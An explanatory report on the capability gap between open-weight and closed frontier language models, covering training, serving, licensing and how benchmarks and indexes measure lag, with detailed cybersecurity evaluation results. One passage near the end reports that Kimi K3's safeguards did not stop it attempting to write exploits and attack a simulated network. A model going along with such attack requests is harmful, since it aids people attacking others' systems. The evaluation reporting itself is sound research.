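# Open-weight versus closed frontier models: how training scale, serving efficiency and hardware access shape the gap

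## What are open-weight and closed frontier models?

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or commands one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer has set by training it on examples. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on suitable computers. A closed model's weights are kept private, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's own service or a cloud company the developer has licensed. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, which excludes stronger systems that laboratories have not released.

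As of December 2026, closed models lead on most measures, and the best open-weight models are a few months behind. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). People in the field disagree about why the gap exists and whether it will last. Understanding their arguments requires a rough knowledge of how developers build these models and what it takes to run them.

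### Weights, tokens and training

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Companies also charge for the use of a model by the token. Amazon, for instance, charges $1 per million tokens that a customer sends to its model Ergo and $3 per million that Ergo produces, according to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*.

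Each token enters a neural network, which is made of layers of connected, simple processing units. The strength of a connection is called a weight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most writers use the two words interchangeably. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

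A model starts with random weights, so its output is noise. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual token more likely. This takes weeks or months and, according to Bengio and colleagues, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The result of pretraining is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little ability to follow instructions.

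Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more frequent. The score reflects human raters' preferences for some tasks, while for mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning has produced models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but uses many more tokens.

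Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, although larger pretraining runs still help. A shortage of chips is therefore hard to work around, because it limits pretraining, reinforcement learning, where the model must generate vast numbers of attempts, and serving customers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

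### Serving, and the mixture-of-experts design

Running a trained model to answer users is called serving, or inference. The operator loads the weights into its chips' memory, and each new token then requires another pass through the network. In a dense model, the simplest design, every token uses every weight, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the arithmetic per token.

Most large open-weight models now avoid this with a design called a mixture of experts. Many of the network's layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The name is a little misleading, because an expert seldom specialises in a subject such as law or chemistry. Training determines how the experts divide the work, and the division often looks arbitrary to people. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026,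 has 1.1 trillion parameters, but only 55 billion, or one in twenty, are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Ergo needs roughly 110 billion operations for each token, compared with 2.2 trillion for a dense model of the same total size.

The saving is in arithmetic, not memory. The next token may go to different experts, so the operator has to keep all 1.1 trillion parameters in memory. Even heavily compressed to four bits each, they would fill 550 gigabytes. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an analysis by the German technology site KIberblick, gives the minimum hardware for this version as four or eight of Nvidia's current data-centre chips, depending on the type.

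For this reason a model's total parameter count can mislead. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, half as many as Ergo, but both models have 55 billion active parameters and so need about the same arithmetic per token. Nemotron's compressed file, as Raschka describes it, is about 330 gibibytes, a little over half the size of Ergo's. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is far larger than either, with 2.8 trillion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. The leading closed developers do not publish parameter counts, so any claim that their models are bigger rests on estimates.

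Anyone may download a frontier-scale open-weight model, but few can run one. Many users instead rent access from a host, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models and sells the output by the token. Amazon is itself a large host. Its cloud service, Bedrock, offered more than 100 open-weight models before it added Ergo.

### What "open" includes

Releasing a model's weights discloses less than open source requires. Open-source software lets anyone read, change and redistribute a program's source code. The equivalent for a language model would include the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that many releases described as open leave these out, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable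 releases with the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, and finds that none came with the account of training data that the definition requires. Full releases do exist. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

For most users, the weights are enough. A company can use them to run a model on its own machines, keep its data in-house and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. A rival developer that downloads Kimi K3 gets all of its current capabilities but only part of the knowledge needed to build its successor. Open-weight developers often share some of the rest in technical reports on their methods.

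Licences can restrict openness further. According to KIberblick, a company selling access to Ergo needs a separate contract with Amazon once the company's total revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. Özcan and colleagues warn, however, that developers often struggle to enforce such terms. Developers also cannot withdraw a release, because copies of the weights stay in circulation.

A closed developer keeps all of this control. Its customers reach the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text and receive the model's reply. The developer sets the price, can watch for misuse, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Open-weight models can also be sold through an API, but their weights can be downloaded too. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's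 customers can use Ergo through Bedrock or download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. A model can also become open-weight after its launch. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and set July 27 as the release date for the weights, so for those eleven days the weights were promised but not available.

### The developers

The table gives the main developers on each side in December 2026, sorted by how they release their best-known large models.

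| Developer | Country | Model family | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open-weight |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Open-weight, with some closed models |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large | Open-weight |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Open-weight |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed |
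| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Closed |

"Open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, Google publishes a family of smaller models called Gemma, and Amazon sells its own closed models under the name Nova. None of these companies depends on these models for its standing at the frontier.

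Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, is the leading open-weight model. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it published scores for eight open-weight models on nine public benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among them on all but one. Amazon ran many of these tests itself and left out DeepSeek, but it had no reason to favor a competitor. The ranking also varies by subject. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on an index of hacking and other cybersecurity skills.

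Four of the six open-weight developers in the table are Chinese, and all three closed ones are American. Usage leans the same way. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. In August 2026 eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens there were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight, by Mozilla's count. (OpenRouter sees only its own traffic. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in these figures, which therefore probably understate the closed share.)

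The divide between open and closed models only partly matches the divide between China and the United States. Amazon and Nvidia publish weights from the United States and Mistral does so from France, while some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, keep certain models closed. The distinction matters because US export rules limit Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. Kimi is an open model from a Chinese company subject to these limits, while Claude is a closed model from an American company that is not. Their scores alone therefore can't show which of these differences produced the gap between them.

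### Two explanations of the gap

On one view, closed laboratories lead because they have more chips, revenue and user data, and they will keep leading as long as that holds. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments. A large customer base brings in revenue for more chips, along with a record of what users want and where the model fails. It may also make each answer cheaper to produce, since an operator that processes many requests together gets more work out of the same hardware. Companies trying to catch up tend to plan as if this view were true. When Amazon conceded that its models lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, it planned to catch up using its own AI chips, data from its retail and logistics businesses, and the size of its engineering teams, according to TNW's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company's strategy is only weak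 evidence about causes, but it does show where people with money at stake think the advantage lies.

The opposing view is that such advantages wear away quickly. Better methods keep lowering the computing needed for a given level of ability, and they spread as researchers publish papers and change employers. Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They describe a resulting fear among investors in closed laboratories that models will become a commodity and the profits will disappear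 if cheap open-weight models stay close enough.

Both camps accept that distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can narrow the gap with the leading model but cannot by itself produce a better one. If imitation were widespread and successful, the result might look much like the present, with open-weight models always near the frontier but seldom at it.

Those who hold the second view usually add that chip controls account for much of the remaining gap. Chip controls work by limiting compute, so this concedes a good deal to the other side. The two sides mainly disagree about why open-weight developers have less compute. One possible reason is that publishing a model's weights lets every host sell it, so the developer gives up revenue that could have paid for the next training run. Ergo's special terms for large hosts look like an attempt to limit that loss. The other possible reason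 is that most of these developers happen to be in China, where the best chips are hard to get.

If location explains the gap, an American company with plenty of chips should be able to release an open-weight model at the frontier whenever it chooses. Amazon has the chips, but Peter DeSantis, the executive who presented its Ergo model, said it was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models, though better than the best from a few months earlier. This is only weak evidence against the location explanation, because Ergo is the first open-weight model Amazon has built from scratch, and inexperience could have held it back as easily as openness.

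## How is the gap measured, and why do the measurements disagree?

DeSantis's remark about Ergo combined two measurements: how capable it is compared with the newest closed models, and how long ago closed models were equally capable. Analysts use both, along with a forecast, and tend to call each one "the gap". So their estimates for the same model can differ by months even when they agree on how good it is.

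### Lag, score gap and forward-looking lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier date when a closed model first reached the same score. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date. The forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will need to reach today's best closed score. It is a forecast, so it depends on assumptions about future progress.

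The gap in points and the lag in months can move in opposite directions. Suppose the closed frontier's score rises by 1 point a month for a calendar year, from 100 to 112, and then by 3 points a month, reaching 130 the following July. The best open-weight model scores 106 at the start of the second year and 118 in July. Over those six months, the gap grows from 6 points to 12, but the lag falls from six months to four, because the closed frontier had reached 118 only in March.

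| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 112 | 130 |
| Best open-weight model | 106 | 118 |
| Score gap | 6 points | 12 points |
| Lag | 6 months | 4 months |
| Forward-looking lag, if open-weight models gain 2 points a month | 3 months | 6 months |

The closed frontier passed a score of 106 six months before January and 118 four months before July, so the lag falls by a third. Over the same half-year, the score gap doubles, and so does the time open-weight models need to close it. Someone who looked only at the lag would conclude that open-weight models were catching up. The three measures move together only while open-weight and closed models improve at the same steady rate.

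A model's lag is also fixed at release, whereas the score gap changes whenever a better model appears. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes an Intelligence Index, scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the same index. Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to cut the score gap from 12 points to 3, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site. By December 4, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), presumably because stronger closed models had come out since. The 93-day lag, measured on a different index, had not changed.

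### Putting models on one scale

Both measures need a single score for each model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it stops distinguishing the best models once they solve nearly all the tasks. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into that score.

The simplest way to combine benchmark scores is a weighted average with hand-chosen weights. Artificial Analysis does this with nine evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objects that short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, make up 58% of the total. The average also ignores how hard each benchmark is and how much it reveals about a model. Still, scaling01 grants that the ranking matches users' experience well, and treats it as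 a measure of everyday usefulness.

Item response theory offers another way. Psychologists developed it for exams, where they want to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. CAISI (2026) uses the simplest version, in which model i solves task j with probability

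p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. Software searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of successes and failures.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their capabilities. A single number therefore describes the gap between them on every task, easy or hard.

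This version is limited by its assumption that all tasks separate strong from weak models equally well. If every model attempts the same tasks, the ranking is the same as one based on the (weighted) share of tasks solved. The method mainly helps by stretching the scale near the top, where a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of success, and by allowing comparisons between models that were given different tests.

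The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, adds a slope for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50%, and α is the slope. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, models with capabilities of 148 and 156 would score 27% and 95% with a steep slope of 0.5, but 45% and 65% with a shallow slope of 0.1. Steep benchmarks separate similar models well but saturate quickly, as Epoch AI explains, while shallow ones remain useful over a wider range. The data determine each slope, which largely replaces the hand-chosen weights used in an average, though people still choose which benchmarks to include.

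The ECI scale has no natural unit, so scores are set relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In its technical report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models that were about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro the same month on nine benchmarks in five domains and published the results on May 1. It concluded that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

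| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
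| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Capability estimate | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

Developers had no easy access to the tasks in the two held-out benchmarks. One is PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The other is ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, which consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

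The capability estimates use a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. CAISI later described the scale as a factor of ten per 400 points, which gives about 14. The results differ because three is a rounded value for the square root of ten. With the factor of 14, GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and 61% of those that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. When V4 Pro already solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 has almost no room to do better, which is why the mathematics scores look level.

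These odds apply to individual tasks. Differences between benchmark averages look smaller because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, the success rate rises from 32% to 71%, which is only about a fivefold increase in the odds.

CAISI, an arm of the US government, says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model. The advance commitment addresses the concern that CAISI picked tests after seeing a Chinese model do badly on them, but the design of the suite still affects the measured lag. CAISI gave each domain a fifth of the weight and divided it equally among the domain's benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 therefore carry a fifth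 each and PortBench a tenth, so the three tests on which V4 Pro does worst make up half the total. A suite with more science and mathematics would have produced a shorter lag.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the 32%, and that figure represents a whole domain. It also capped the number of tokens each model could use on the agent tasks, which lowers the scores of models that need more tokens to reach an answer. Outsiders can't repeat the PortBench result, because publishing the tasks would spoil the test.

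The ECI uses a different method, and its result for V4 Pro agrees well with CAISI's. V4 Pro scored 149.24, just under GPT-5's 150, which Epoch AI had recorded eight and a half months earlier. But Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.00. The first closed model above that level was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so K2.6 lagged by only five months. The two open-weight models' scores differ by less than two points, well within the margin of error, yet their lags differ by three and a half months. The closed frontier had hardly moved between August and November 2025, so a tiny difference in score produced a large difference in lag.

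The measured gap also depends on how strictly an analyst defines "the same score". Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of the day trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted a closed model as matched if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores, so a match meant only that the closed model was not clearly better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure fits better with the average score gap of 8 points over the same period, which would take about seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

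### Kimi K3, one model with many lags

In July 2026, Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up with closed models in Moonshot's own results, but it trailed on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and all three closed models were at most 49 days old. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and that none covered cybersecurity, chemistry, biology or work with very long documents. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

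Models are released one at a time, so an analyst calculating a lag can rarely find a closed model with exactly the same score as the open one. scaling01 used two methods. One brackets K3 between the closed models that score just above and just below it. The other draws a trend line through each country's best models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines.

| Score used | Bracketing models | Trend lines |
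|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI (155.5) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The central estimates within the brackets were 1.5 and 5.3 months. Most of the difference between the rows comes from what the two indexes test and how they combine the results. K3 was strong on the coding and agent tasks that dominate the first index, and weaker on the mathematics and knowledge tests that count for more in the ECI. The columns differ because a trend line averages over several releases, so it discounts a single unusually good one. K3 was not such an exception on the ECI, where its preliminary score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line, as thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3*.

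To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7 and scaling01 estimated at 161 on the ECI. The trend for all Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% range of roughly nine to fourteen months. Moonshot's steeper trend reaches it in December 2026, after 8.6 months, and Z.ai's after 8.8. These figures are about twice the ordinary ECI lag because they measure the distance to a much stronger model, and they assume that the trends continue.

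An official ECI score has since replaced the preliminary one. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, K3 scored 157.33, almost two points higher than scaling01 had calculated. It still fell between the same two closed models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, so the estimated lag remained 4.4 to 5.3 months. K3 scored 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5, the best closed model on that list. However, K3's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 154.7 to 159.7. If the closed models' scores are treated as exact, the lower end corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the upper end to less than three.

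CAISI has tested K3 only on cybersecurity. Neither CAISI nor Epoch AI appears to have published an overall score for K3.1 Pro by early December 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether Moonshot has met the December date its trend line implied.

### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can read the tasks in a public benchmark, and some of those tasks end up in training data. Developers can also raise a model's score by repeatedly adjusting it to a known test, or by training it on very similar tasks, without improving it as much at other things. Private benchmarks offer some protection from both problems.

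A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The comparison divided each benchmark into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed and the first open-weight model to cross each step. Epoch AI likewise warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its own four-month average may therefore be too low.

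Secrecy may not account for all of the difference. All three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private, so the difference could also come from open-weight models being weaker at reasoning. People who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models, to keep the questions away from the developer, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up incorrectly. Some closed developers have also had partial access to supposedly private tests, which would inflate the lag.

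CAISI's results avoid the hosting problem because it downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and, in June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and ran them on its own cloud servers. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and by 34 points on PortBench, which is private. Both test programming, so a difference in subject can't explain the disparity, but the tasks differ in kind and SWE-Bench Verified is closer to its ceiling. V4 Pro also trailed by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark that DeepSeek had left out of its technical report. A developer's choice of which tests to report can therefore affect the apparent gap as much as whether the tests are private.

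The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which gives a lag of about six months. That is shorter than V4 Pro's eight months, but CAISI had since dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a second cybersecurity benchmark, so part of the difference may come from the change in tests. The mathematics tests used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without its instructions on how to lay out an answer.

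### Why the subject matters: the case of cybersecurity

An overall score hides large differences between subjects. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cybersecurity. CAISI's figures therefore imply a cyber lag of about four months, two months shorter than the model's overall lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly.

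Even within cybersecurity, the measured gap depends on the length of the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks, but on the ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the main range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether models stall from a lack of hacking skill or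 from losing track of a long plan.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, which measures how long tasks take human experts and then tests whether models can complete them, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that this version combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The four estimates cover different models and periods, so they do not measure the same quantity, but they fall between four and seven months, a narrower spread than the one among overall estimates.

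Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well short of the frontier. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had models build exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a cyber range (a simulated network), K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months, and their overall cyber estimate for K3 rests on the exploit test alone.

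K3.1 Pro's cyber scores will be harder to interpret because Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score would partly reflect that choice, and a lag based on it would overstate how far behind Moonshot is.

### How many tokens a model may use

A score also depends on the token limit, because longer reasoning usually improves results. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5, measured by how long they take a human expert. Lyptus found that this task length doubles every 5.7 months, so the higher limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

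CAISI therefore gives all models the same budget, one million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half that for SWE-Bench Verified. Output tokens count in full and input tokens at a small fraction. A shared budget penalises models that use many tokens, but a very high limit would hide their inefficiency. AISI tested the effect of its own limit by raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, on a larger set of tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models, which suggests that the limit had little effect on the lag AISI measured.

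Kimi K3 shows how a score alone can make a model look better than it is. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 needed 132 million output tokens to complete the nine evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index, 21% fewer than Kimi K2.6. But on AA-Briefcase, a separate test of longer office tasks, K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that K3 took about two and a half times as long per task as Claude Fable 5, partly because Moonshot's own service was slow. The standard lag figures don't count this time. scaling01 argues that they therefore understate the gap, because a laboratory or country with limited chips can run fewer copies of a model that needs more computing for the same result.

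### Models that laboratories hold back

All of these comparisons use models that people outside the laboratory could test. Epoch AI notes that closed developers do not always release their strongest models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimates of the gap may therefore be too low. Leaving out a model such as Claude Mythos Preview can change the measured gap. Anthropic's staff could use it from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 had to estimate its score because there was no official one.

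Counting a hidden model affects some measures of the gap more than others. In mid-April, the best closed model in Epoch AI's list led the best open-weight model by nearly 8 points, 158.6 to 150.9. Including Mythos Preview, at 161, would have widened the score gap to about 10. Counting Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic's staff got it adds only nine days to Kimi K3's lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's score on March 5. A hidden model far above the open-weight frontier changes the score gap and the forward-looking lag, but it barely changes the ordinary lag until open-weight models approach its level.

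Open-weight developers also hold back models while they finish and test them, so secrecy distorts the comparison only to the extent that closed laboratories wait longer to release theirs. scaling01 guesses, without direct evidence, that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month. scaling01 also suspects, again without direct evidence, that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back much stronger models when K3 came out, partly because of legal uncertainty.

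Developers can also restrict some of a model's abilities after releasing it. CAISI and AISI ran their cyber tests on the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network, so for someone who wants that kind of help, the practical gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller than the test scores suggest.

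## How quickly have open-weight models caught up since 2023?

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. TIME gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024. It matched the first version of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model when it came out about 16 months earlier, in March 2023. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about 3 months.

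Much of the drop comes from a change of method, so it overstates how quickly open models caught up. The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023, so it includes the period for which the earlier report found a lag of about a year.

### Epoch AI's averages

For the 2025 estimate, Epoch AI used the ECI to measure how long after closed models open-weight models reached each score that both groups had achieved. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Statistical ties counted as matches, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4's 126 in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4 came out.

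Llama 3.1 405B came out two months after DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the best closed model and only a month old. Llama was therefore 16 months behind measured from GPT-4's release, but one month behind measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both counts are defensible because closed models had improved so little in between. On the ECI, the frontier rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. With such slow growth, a difference of a point or two could change a lag by a year, so lags from 2023 and early 2024 make a poor baseline. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median stay at the top since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

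The later average of 4 months, or 8 points, covers only January to May 2026. Epoch AI called that gap slightly larger than the one from October, but the difference is too small to show that open-weight models were falling behind, since 4 months lies well inside the earlier interval. The calculations also differ, because the earlier average is taken over scores and the later one over days. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and worked out how long ago the closed frontier had been at that level.

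By early December 2026, Epoch AI had not published a newer general average of the lag, only figures for single subjects such as cybersecurity. Mozilla's later estimate is a lag of 4.4 months, based on data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a human would need for the tasks a model completes half the time.

These figures all compare open-weight with closed models. Epoch AI also compared Chinese with American models, using data up to December 2025, and found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Part of the difference comes from the matching rule, which required scores within one point of each other. Another part arises because Meta and the French company Mistral built the best open-weight models of 2023, and Chinese companies did so only later. *How far behind are open models*, the comparison of 17 public and private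 benchmarks, repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models and found a notably larger gap before July 2024 but hardly any change after that.

### Lags at release, from Llama 3.1 to Amazon Ergo

An average doesn't show how far behind each model was, so Raschka calculated a lag for each major open-weight release since May 2024. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which uses the same scale over time, unlike the company's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. Raschka counts a model as released on the day its weights became public. The table compares five of these lags with those the same rule gives using Epoch AI's ECI scores from September 1, 2026.

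| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | 71 days | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | 95 days | 144 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 64 days | not yet released |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | 175 days | not yet released |

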